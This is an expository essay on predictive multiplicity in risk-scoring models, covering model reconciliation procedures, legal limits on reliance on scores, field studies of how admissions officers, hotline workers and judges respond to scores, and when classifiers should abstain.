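Averaging the models' scores doesn't show which model was wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) uses the disagreement between models to find out. Nobody can observe Anna's probability of cancer, because she either has it or doesn't. But a hospital can observe what share of a large group of women has cancer, and a model whose average score for the group is far from that share must be wrong about the group.

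Their procedure, called Reconcile, starts with two models and two settings. One setting, ε, is how far apart two scores must be to count as a disagreement. The other, α, is the share of people about whom the models may still disagree at the end. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Find everyone whose two scores differ by more than ε. If they make up less than α of the population, stop.
2. Divide these people into two groups, those to whom model A gives the higher score and those to whom model B does.
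3. In each group, compare each model's average score with the share of people who turned out positive. Pick the combination of model and group with the worst mismatch, measured as the group's share of the population times the squared gap.
4. Shift that model's scores for that group up or down by the gap, so that they are right on average. Then return to step 1.

In an invented example with 1,000 women, ε is 10 percentage points and α is 5%. Model A gives 100 of the women, including Anna, a score of 70%, and model B gives the same women 40%. The models roughly agree about everyone else. According to records, 45 of the 100 had cancer, so A is off by 25 points and B by 5. The procedure lowers A's score for all 100 to 45%, which reduces A's squared error over the whole population by 0.1 × 0.25², or 0.00625. The two scores are now 5 points apart, which no longer counts as a disagreement, so the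 procedure stops.

The procedure has to end because a large disagreement always means that at least one model is wrong, and correcting it reduces that model's error. If A's scores exceed B's by more than ε throughout a group, their averages for the group also differ by more than ε, so at least one average is off from the true share by ε/2 or more. At least one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of the population, so correcting the worst mismatch lowers a model's squared error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. Rounding in the full version halves this guarantee. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop, and they stop only when the models nearly agree.

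This seems to contradict the finding that many equally accurate models disagree. Roth and colleagues explain that the disagreement comes from restricting the search to one class of models, such as linear classifiers. Correcting a linear model adds an exception for a group of people, so the new model is no longer linear, and it is more accurate than the one it replaced. Wide disagreement between two accurate models is therefore a sign that somebody could build a better one.

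The corrections need data that neither model was trained on. The amount doesn't depend on how complicated the models are, but it grows quickly as the settings get stricter. Under the guarantee that Roth and colleagues prove, halving α takes roughly eight times as many cases, and halving ε takes four times as many.

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models for five datasets, including the COMPAS records on reoffending. The models in each pair had similar errors, but their predictions differed by more than 20 points for at least 5% of people. The procedure always finished within 7 rounds, well below the theoretical limits, which averaged about 2,800. It lowered the models' errors, and in nearly every case no disagreements of that size remained.

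With more than two models, the order in which a developer reconciles them can make the result arbitrary again. Behzad and colleagues found that one order gave a squared error of 0.155 on an income dataset, and another gave 0.146. On the COMPAS data, the order could change the remaining ambiguity or discrepancy by more than 10 percentage points. Reconciliation had lower squared error than majority voting or choosing a model at random, but plain averaging did better on the one dataset with a numerical outcome. The advantage of reconciliation was clearer when some of the models were bad. Replacing two or three models with random guessing was enough to ruin a majority vote, but the reconciled model still performed well as long as one good model remained.

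Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, adapted the idea to sets of 25 good models on four datasets. Their version repeatedly picks the pairs that disagree most, identifies the model in each pair that did worse on the disputed cases, and shifts its scores towards a blend of the true outcomes and the original average of all 25. It keeps a correction only if the model's squared error falls. The share of comparisons in which two models differed by more than 5 points fell by 91% to 99.8%. Accuracy stayed close to that of averaging, ranging from 0.7% lower to 2.6% higher.

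They also tested two other methods. Local patching compares each model's scores with the outcomes of similar cases and shifts the scores if they are mostly too high or mostly too low. This reduced disagreement less and lowered accuracy somewhat. Outlier correction relabels a positive case as negative before retraining if the models on average gave it a very low score. This may be sensible when the record is wrong, but in Anna's hospital it could relabel a real cancer of an unusual kind as benign, and the models would then agree because the method had removed the evidence against them. Outlier correction didn't reliably reduce disagreement on its own, and adding it to pairwise reconciliation made the results worse, with disagreement falling by only 57% to 67%.

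### The disagreement that remains

Even successfully reconciled models give conflicting scores for a few people. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey, who belongs to the 1% on whom two such models still differ. His true probability remains uncertain, but because such cases are rare, an institution can send them to a panel of experts. It can also use whichever score favours the person. That suits a loan applicant, who clearly wants the loan, but not Anna, who could be harmed by either a missed cancer or a needless operation.

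Models can also give nearly the same score and still recommend different actions, if the threshold lies between their scores. Reconciling them may even make a decision worse. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) gives an example with eight patients, in which a hospital treats those who score above 50%. Two models disagree about two of the patients. After reconciliation they agree about all eight, but one model now recommends treating a patient it had rightly recommended leaving untreated. The correction improved a group's scores on average but pushed one member's score over the threshold. The paper proposes a procedure that also corrects the scores separately for each recommended action. To use it, a developer has to know in advance how the decision-makers weigh the possible harms.

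Agreement between models also doesn't make their estimates true. Roth and colleagues compare two imaginary climates. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God decided at random, before the start of time, which days would be rainy. Past weather records would look the same in both. Likewise, two models may both give each of 100 women a 45% chance of cancer because neither uses the one measurement that separates the 45 who have it from the 55 who don't.

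Errors that all the models share also survive, because Reconcile acts only where models disagree. Haghighat and colleagues measured how far the final scores were from the outcomes of similar people, and pairwise reconciliation reduced this distance by only 1% to 5%. The measure is imperfect because it also rewards extreme scores. Majority voting, which corrects no model, reduced the distance by 8% to 29%. Whatever the measure shows, averaging and reconciliation can reduce the influence of arbitrary modelling choices, but they can't add what the gynaecologist sees in the consulting room or turn a prediction of costs into a prediction of needs. Two of the three premises for partial authority therefore still hold.

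### When does an arbitrary decision wrong someone?

Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision can be unfortunate for someone without wronging them. They consider what a rejected loan applicant might mean by calling an algorithm arbitrary. She can't mean that it follows no rules, because it does follow rules. If she means that it was unpredictable, she has a complaint only if the lender promised to use certain criteria or led her to rely on them. Most plausibly, she means that the algorithm serves the lender's own aims badly by turning away people who would have repaid. But a lender has no duty to its applicants to pursue its own profit efficiently.

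Under Creel and Hellman's definition, a loan applicant would have to point to a method that serves the lender better to show that a decision was arbitrary. An equally accurate model that favours her serves the lender no better, so it wouldn't show that the decision was arbitrary, let alone that it wronged her.

Their exceptions include many of the decisions in which classifiers matter most. Criminal justice carries its own duties of accuracy because so much is at stake for the defendant. Discrimination by race or sex is wrong whether or not it is efficient. Their argument also assumes that the decision-maker may pursue her own interests, which a doctor may not do. A hospital that knows good models disagree about Anna and does nothing may fail in its duty to act for her benefit. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) adds that decisions in law and medicine are typically single and high-stakes,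 with no equivalent alternative.

An arbitrary decision is morally different when many institutions make the same one. If every lender uses the same model, a person it wrongly rejects can't borrow anywhere. Creel and Hellman call such a system an algorithmic leviathan and argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification that an arbitrary rule can't provide. Competition between suppliers may not prevent this, because different companies often train on the same data. Creel and Hellman cite a finding that medical deep-learning studies drew their patients disproportionately from California, Massachusetts and New York. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) notes that some decisions, such as a country's immigration decisions, are deliberately left to a single decision-maker.

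This conflicts with reconciliation. When lenders use different models, an applicant rejected by one may be accepted by another, and Black and colleagues describe this variety as a natural defence against exclusion across a whole sector. If all lenders reconciled their models with one another, each decision would depend less on chance, but the same people would be rejected everywhere. Creel and Hellman would rather break up this uniformity, even if individual decisions remain arbitrary.

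Black and colleagues disagree with them about isolated decisions. They point out that US credit laws seem designed to prevent careless decisions by lenders whether or not the applicant can go elsewhere. They illustrate the problem with a study of 500,000 credit files, in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three credit bureaus. Yet the laws they discuss generally require a lender to explain a rejection. The lender has to justify its choice of model only if someone shows that the model has an unequal effect on a protected group.

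As a remedy, Black and colleagues propose a "meta-rule", a written set of requirements that a model must meet besides accuracy, with reasons for each. For a loan model, it might require 95% accuracy, the use of recent banking activity only, and nearly equal rates of correct approval across demographic groups. If several models qualify, the developer can combine them or deliberately choose one at random. Black and colleagues distinguish this random choice, which the developer can defend, from an arbitrary choice that nobody noticed making. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Kim, Black and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that companies should have a legal duty to search for models with less discriminatory effects before they use one.

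Whether an arbitrary score leads to an arbitrary decision also depends on the person who reads the score. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), research on multiplicity has generally not tested this.

### How courts and regulators limit reliance on a score

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin came close to making partial authority a rule. COMPAS had rated Eric Loomis a high risk, and the trial judge mentioned the rating when he sent Loomis to prison. Loomis argued that this violated due process, partly because the company that sells COMPAS keeps its workings secret and partly because the scores rest on data about groups. The court allowed judges to consider such scores but not to use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised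 in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and they must receive a written warning about the tool's limitations. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The Wisconsin rule is weak because nobody can easily check whether a judge has obeyed it. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this, but a judge may sincerely believe such a statement and be wrong.

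SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay, and banks use it to decide on loans. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

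The ruling makes it harder to evade the rules by having an employee sign off on every score. Where Article 22 applies, an automated decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the person also has the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. But the Court did not say what share of decisions must follow the score before reliance counts as strong. Frequent agreement does not prove blind reliance either, because a careful loan officer would also often agree with an accurate score.

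Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can interpret an output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially when a system gives recommendations to a person who makes the decision. The article doesn't require providers to show that people actually resist wrong outputs, so a warning on the screen might satisfy the wording without changing anyone's behaviour.

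The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date of these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the courts, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The agreement has no legal force until both institutions adopt it, so anyone planning by the later dates should check the published amendment.

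In the United States, the form of an output can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. A 2016 law exempts some decision support from the rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must support a health professional's recommendations and let her review their basis independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or signals, so a skin scanner like DermaSensor's doesn't qualify.

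In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted this exemption narrowly. Software could qualify if it listed treatment or diagnostic options, but not if it gave a single specific directive. The agency also treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output, so Anna's 70% would have counted against the exemption. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position on single recommendations. It does not intend to enforce the device rules when software gives a single recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. The developer must therefore judge in advance that a competent doctor would have no reasonable alternative, which is hard when good models disagree about a patient.

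## Do experts' decisions follow the particular score they are shown?

Rules on human oversight are based on the assumption that people who are free to depart from a score will weigh it rather than simply copy it. A developer's choice among several good models should then matter little, but if people do copy the score, that arbitrary choice can determine who goes to jail or gets a university place. Researchers have looked for this effect in an admissions office, a child-welfare hotline and several courts, and the results differ.

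### An experiment in college admissions

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes an experiment at a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Test scores had become optional during the pandemic while applications rose, and the university wanted a signal to help officers decide where to focus. The researchers built two models that predicted whether the university would admit an applicant, using school records, essays, activities and background. They trained Model 1 on one earlier year of applications and Model 2 on two. In pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant from 2020–21, Model 1 scored the admitted applicant higher 86.9% of the time, and Model 2 did so 87.8% of the time.

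Officers saw each score as a decile from 1 to 10, where 10 marked the tenth of applicants with the best predicted chances. The two models gave different deciles to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants. Beside each applicant's file, officers saw the decile from one randomly chosen model, without knowing which. They also read recommendation letters and counsellors' reports, which neither model used, and no score automatically admitted or eliminated anyone.

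The researchers wanted to measure algorithmic sensitivity, their term for the change in the chance of a favourable decision when the decision-maker sees a higher score instead of a lower one for the same person. It is the average of Y(H) − Y(L), where Y(H) is 1 if officers would admit the applicant after seeing the higher score and 0 if they wouldn't, and Y(L) is the same for the lower score. If officers would admit 40% of a group after seeing the higher scores and 30% after seeing the lower ones, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. The definition doesn't require knowing which decision is correct.

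Nobody can observe both Y(H) and Y(L) for one applicant, and comparing high scorers with low scorers would be misleading because high scorers usually have stronger files. Among applicants whom Model 1 scored higher, however, a random draw alone determined whether that score or Model 2's lower one was displayed, so the two halves should otherwise be alike. The same holds for applicants whom Model 2 scored higher. The researchers estimated the effect separately in these two groups and then averaged the results. If they had compared all applicants shown with Model 1's score to all those shown with Model 2's, the effects would have cancelled out, because each model gave the higher score about half the time.

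Because neither model was known to be worse, the researchers could vary the score without knowingly giving officers a less reliable prediction. Deliberately showing them an unfairly low score would have been unethical.

Among applicants whose Model 1 score was higher than their Model 2 score, the university admitted 4.5% of those whose higher score was shown and 4.2% of those whose lower score was shown. Among applicants whose Model 2 score was higher, it admitted 4.3% and 3.7%, respectively. The combined effect of showing the higher score was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it is not clearly different from zero.

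### What the null result leaves open

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. The university admitted only about 4.0% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so an extra 1.1 points would increase an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that officers simply copy the score, but not an effect large enough to matter to an applicant.

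Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed decile. This isn't good evidence that the scores influenced decisions, though the researchers take it as a sign that they did. The models had learned from the university's past decisions, so a strong file would lead to both a high score and an offer even if no officer looked at the score. Similarly, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) found in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that decisions in a Wisconsin bail court became harsher as a risk score rose, including in cases where the judge had not seen the score.

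Officers may have given the score little weight, or they may have used it but discounted small differences. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every application came with a score. Someone could also follow a score exactly and still show no sensitivity to it, if both scores lead to the same decision, as Anna's 70% and 40% do. Likewise, moving an applicant from the fourth decile to the sixth may not change the decision if the university rejects almost everyone in both.

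To check this, the researchers looked at 3,561 applicants who received different scores from the models, including at least one 9 or 10. The average effect was again only about half a percentage point, though the smaller sample makes the estimate less precise. They also checked whether larger disagreements had larger effects. The table combines the admission rates for both directions of disagreement.

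| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| 2 deciles | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| 3 deciles | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% |
| 4 deciles | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| 5 deciles | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| 6 deciles | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% |

The paper prints some of these differences with the sign reversed, which hides how large the effect looks at three deciles. Where Model 1's score was three deciles higher, the university admitted 5.3% of applicants when officers saw that score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one. At five deciles the effect is strong in the opposite direction, and it is hard to see why officers would reward a three-decile advantage but punish a five-decile one. The corrected figures still support the paper's conclusion that there is no consistent pattern, although I don't find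 the three-decile result reassuring.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The admissions experiment varied the score for the same applicant, while a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed a comparison of cases with similar displayed scores but different underlying evidence. Workers on the county's hotline decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, reflecting the predicted chance that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to turn the report down.

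The fault entered zeros for some facts the county had on record, so the tool showed wrong scores, though most were close to the correct ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they had it, but among reports that qualified as mandatory on the recalculated scores, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also resisted many of the tool's errors. Of the reports displayed with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Among reports that should have been labelled mandatory, the share they investigated hardly varied with the displayed score, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

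They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated overestimated reports noticeably less often only in the top range. They investigated 57% of the reports that the screen wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports with that label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers heard the call themselves and could look up the county's records, which still showed the correct facts. The workers had also learned the job before the tool existed, and people hired later might find it harder to notice an error. These explanations are plausible but untested, because the fault did not occur at random and nobody varied what the workers could see.

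### Scores that come with a recommendation

The effects were larger in Virginia and Kentucky, where courts attached a recommended decision to the score. From the early 2000s, Virginia's sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders whose risk score fell below a cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were almost equally risky. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. A small difference in score, which another good model might easily have produced, therefore affected whether people were locked up and for how long.

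Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders for whom the guidelines recommended it. They were especially lenient with young defendants, because youth raises the risk score but has long been treated as a reason for leniency at sentencing. Young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants', compared with 15 points in a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations. The tool changed which nonviolent offenders went to prison but not how many. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the version of their study published in 2024 also reports no detectable gains in public safety.

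A recommendation can influence a judge even when it adds no information about risk. Kentucky's judges already had access to a risk level (low, moderate or high) when a June 2011 law added a recommendation of no money bail for low and moderate cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. Across low and moderate cases, decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Some of this rise may have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made discussing them mandatory. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

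The proposed explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. In a simple model, a judge compares the expected loss to herself from each decision. Suppose money bail keeps a defendant in jail half the time, and she assigns a loss of 1 to detaining him and 4 to releasing someone who then commits a crime. Money bail has an expected loss of 0.5, and leniency has an expected loss of 4p, where p is the chance of a crime, so she sets money bail if p is above 12.5%. If the law recommends leniency, she can point to the recommendation when a defendant she released commits a crime. If that halves her loss from the crime to 2, her threshold doubles to 25%, and she no longer sets money bail for a defendant with a 20% risk.

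This would explain why leniency also rose by about 15 points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges would have learned little from seeing their risk level. But judges who overrode the recommendation had to give a reason, if only a few words such as "flight risk", so some may have followed it to avoid the effort. The data don't separate this motive from the wish to avoid blame.

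### A randomized trial in bail courts

The Wisconsin court mentioned above, in Dane County, took part in a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a companion formula turns the scores into a bail recommendation. Court staff gave the PSA to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. In the first 1,891 cases, the judge asked for no bail money from about 75% of defendants without the PSA and 74% with it, which suggests the tool had almost no effect.

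That average combines changes in opposite directions. A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), found that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation about 75% of the time when the judge could see it and about 70% when the judge could not, a difference of 5.6 percentage points. The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), show the same tendency. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% could leave without paying when the PSA was available, compared with 58% when it was not.

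None of this measurably changed defendants' behaviour. The rate of new crime was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. Danser and colleagues suggest that the PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and that bail deterred few people. They estimate that the bail decision could change the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested.

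*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, where judges had much less information. They decided from paper files without a hearing, and the arresting officer's account was usually a paragraph or two long. Judges released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they had no PSA and 23.6% when they had one. When the PSA recommended release, judges made that decision in about 20% of cases without seeing the PSA and about 28% with it, so they still rejected most of these recommendations.

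Overall agreement with the PSA rose by about 6 points in Utah, where judges had little other information about a case, and by almost the same amount in Wisconsin. This suggests that a lack of other evidence doesn't make judges defer to a score, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the two places differ in many other ways.

### Why the settings differ

The Kentucky study gives the best evidence on the effect of any single feature, because the recommendation was introduced while the method of calculating risk stayed the same. Officials are influenced more by a score that comes with a recommendation, which takes some of the blame off them if they follow it, than by one that only describes the case. The admissions office had neither a recommendation nor a cut-off. Its experiment also made a smaller change than the others, replacing one score with another about two deciles away on average,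 whereas the bail trials compared having a tool with not having one.

The difference between officers and judges may also be smaller than it looks. An effect of 5 or 6 percentage points would more than double the admission rate in a group where only 4% are admitted. In relative terms, release without cash bail rose by 29% in Utah, and the results of the admissions experiment are compatible with an increase of about 27%.

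### Is ignoring a score a safeguard or a waste?

Low sensitivity to the score protects people from arbitrary differences between models, but it doesn't show that decisions are good, since decisions made by tossing a coin would have no sensitivity at all. The benefit of departing from a score depends on how well people choose when to do it. Workers at the Allegheny hotline seem to have chosen well. Among the reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that they investigated, the county opened a case or provided services for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. However, the decision to provide services is also a human judgement and doesn't prove that a child was in danger.

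The evidence from bail courts conflicts. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA automatically would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have stayed out of trouble without it. A hospital or court therefore can't infer from results elsewhere whether its own staff's overrides help or harm.

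Experts sometimes depart from a score for reasons other than improving on its prediction. A Virginia judge who spares a 19-year-old may agree that he is likely to reoffend and still think prison is wrong for someone his age. Imai and colleagues add that a risk score describes what will happen without an intervention, while a judge also needs to know how the decision would change that. Among three defendants with the same high score, bail could prevent one from committing a crime, make no difference to another, and push the third towards crime. A judge who treats them differently may be using the score correctly.

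Admissions officers may lose little if they don't follow the scores. The models predicted what the same office would have decided in earlier years, so an officer who followed them closely would mostly repeat past decisions. The scores might still have helped officers notice strong applicants they would miss when reading quickly, but to test that, the researchers would have had to leave some applications without a score.

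## When should a classifier abstain, and how is the threshold set?

The admissions officers saw a score beside every application, even where the two models disagreed widely. A classifier can instead abstain, withholding its answer and leaving the case to a person. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, compares this to a general practitioner seeing a patient with ambiguous symptoms. The doctor can either risk a wrong diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money.

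The effect of abstaining depends on who decides the cases where the classifier does give an answer. In *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person checks every output from systems in which a program assigns each case to either the machine or a person. Most of the methods below suit the second arrangement, where the classifier's answer is final whenever it gives one. Anna's gynaecologist decides every case herself, so an abstention would only remove a piece of advice. How people react to that is a separate question.

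### Weighing an error against a referral

The basic rule comes from research on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) treated reading as a statistical decision, with separate weights for errors, referrals and correct readings. In the simplest version, now called Chow's rule, a correct answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of d. If the most likely category has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. Answering is therefore at least as good as referring when 1 − p ≤ d, or p ≥ 1 − d.

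If a referral is a fifth as bad as an error, the classifier should answer only when its top probability is at least 80%. With two categories, the top probability is never below 50%, so a referral is never worth making if it is at least half as bad as an error. Probabilities far from the threshold don't need to be precise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with an 80% threshold, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

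In medicine, the two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Suppose a missed case of a disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 1 and a referral costs 0.5. If p is now the probability that the patient has the disease, the expected costs are:

- 10p for clearing the patient
- 1 − p for declaring the patient ill
- 0.5 for a referral

The classifier should abstain when p, the probability that the patient is ill, is between 5% and 50%. Below that range, clearing the patient costs less on average than a referral, and above it, declaring the patient ill does. Without the option to refer, the classifier would switch from "clear" to "ill" at about 9%, where the average costs of the two answers, 10p and 1 − p, are equal. Both are about 0.91 at that point, so a referral saves the most for patients near it and is never worthwhile if it costs more than 0.91.

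These costs make the range for abstaining lopsided. The classifier refers a patient with an 8% risk, although she is 92% likely to be healthy, but labels a patient with a 55% risk "ill". A rule based only on whether the top probability is high enough can't produce this pattern.

Suppose two equally accurate models give the same patient 4% and 8%. Under the first, clearing her has an expected cost of 0.4, less than the cost of a referral, so the output is "clear". Under the second, the expected cost is 0.8, more than the cost of a referral, so the output is "refer". Abstention therefore doesn't remove the arbitrariness described earlier, because the models can also disagree about when to abstain.

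Mistakes matter less near the edge of the range, though. If her true risk is 4%, referring her unnecessarily adds 0.1 to the expected cost, and if it is 8%, wrongly clearing her adds 0.3. Clearing a patient whose true risk is 40% would add 3.5.

### The trade-off between errors and answers

Raising the threshold usually leaves fewer errors among the answers but sends more cases to people. In an invented example, a calibrated classifier examines 1,000 cases. Its confidence is 99% for 400 cases, 95% for 200, 85% for 200, 70% for 100 and 55% for 100. The answer rate is the share of cases it answers. The last column counts each error as 1 and each referral as 0.2.

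| Lowest confidence at which it answers | Answer rate | Errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 119 | 11.9% | 119 |
| 70% | 90% | 74 | 8.2% | 94 |
| 85% | 80% | 44 | 5.5% | 84 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 | 2.3% | 94 |
| 99% | 40% | 4 | 1.0% | 124 |

The first 100 referrals prevent 45 errors by the classifier. The last 200 prevent only 10, so the classifier would have answered the other 190 correctly. The total cost is lowest in the 85% row, as Chow's rule implies when a referral costs 0.2. If a referral cost 0.1, the total would be lowest in the 95% row.

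In practice, a classifier may have to refer many cases to experts for a moderate improvement in performance. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* describes a system for detecting additional illnesses in patients' electronic records. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.70 when it answered every case. To reach 0.82, it had to refer 49% of patients to a human expert, while a version without information about uncertainty had to refer 54%.

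Few hospitals can say how many referrals are as bad as one missed cancer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sets out three ways to choose a threshold, and only the first requires a stated cost of referral:

1. State the costs and minimize the total.
2. Set a maximum error rate and answer as many cases as possible within it.
3. Set a minimum answer rate and make as few errors as possible.

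In the table, a maximum error rate of 3% leads to the 95% threshold, and a minimum answer rate of 80% leads to the 85% threshold. Recent work often takes the third route, including *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) and *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025). This route is easy to carry out. To answer 80% of cases, a developer ranks 1,000 earlier cases from highest to lowest confidence and uses the confidence of the 800th as the threshold, without needing to know how those cases turned out.

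The second and third methods still imply a judgement about how bad an abstention is compared with an error, although nobody has to state it. A hospital that chooses the 95% row over the 85% row makes 200 more referrals to prevent 30 errors. This is sensible only if a referral is less than 0.15 times as bad as an error.

### When the confidence is unreliable

Chow's rule gives the best decisions only if the probabilities are exact, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says they can't be known exactly in practice. Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a referral has a loss of 0.1, and an overconfident classifier gives 95% to cases that it gets right only 80% of the time. It will answer these cases because their estimated loss is 0.05, but their actual expected loss is 0.2, twice the loss from referring them.

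A developer can reduce this problem by measuring the error rate at each threshold on past cases with known outcomes. The classifier's confidence then only has to be higher, on the whole, for right answers than for wrong ones, even if it isn't a correct probability. If a classifier is overconfident about one category, the developer can also set a separate threshold for each category, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes. For example, the classifier might answer "malignant" at 90% confidence but "benign" only at 97%.

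These corrections can fail when the cases change. A threshold that gives a 2% error rate in one hospital may give a higher one in another, because calibration often doesn't carry over. The share of cases the classifier answers can change too, so a clinic that planned for 200 referrals a month might receive 500. A hospital that adopts a classifier from elsewhere therefore needs to check the threshold on its own patients.

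### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons a classifier might abstain: ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous if the classifier can't reliably separate the categories for cases like it, and novel if it differs too much from everything in the training data.

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (Schuster, 2024) illustrates abstention with a breast tumour classifier that uses two measurements, the size and shape of the cell nuclei. A new tumour is ambiguous if malignant and benign tumours often share its measurements, and novel if no earlier tumour had measurements close to its own.

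More data of the same kind may not help with ambiguous cases because, according to Hendrickx and colleagues, the inputs may not determine the outcome or the type of model may be too simple. For example, the model may only be able to draw a straight line between categories that a curve separates. Novel cases can come from a broken sensor, a change in the population, a deliberate attempt to fool the classifier, or a situation that the training data did not include.

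A confidence threshold is meant for ambiguous cases and can miss novel ones. Suppose a model computes the log-odds of cancer as −5 plus 0.1 for each millimetre of a mass's diameter. A 30 mm mass has log-odds of −2, or a probability of 12%. If a nurse types 300 instead of 30, the log-odds become 25 and the probability rises to almost exactly 100%. The mistake makes the model more confident, so no confidence threshold would catch it.

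A developer can catch cases unlike the training data with a separate filter that checks each case before it reaches the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any classifier, but that it generally can't detect ambiguous cases because it doesn't use the classifier's output. A hospital concerned about both problems also needs a check that does use that output.

### Abstaining when good models disagree

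A third approach is to train several models and abstain when they disagree. In the earlier example, classifiers A and B confidently gave opposite labels to 40 of 1,000 women. If the hospital referred those 40, the error rate among the others would be 3.1% instead of 5%. The 30 women whom both models mislabelled would still get a wrong answer.

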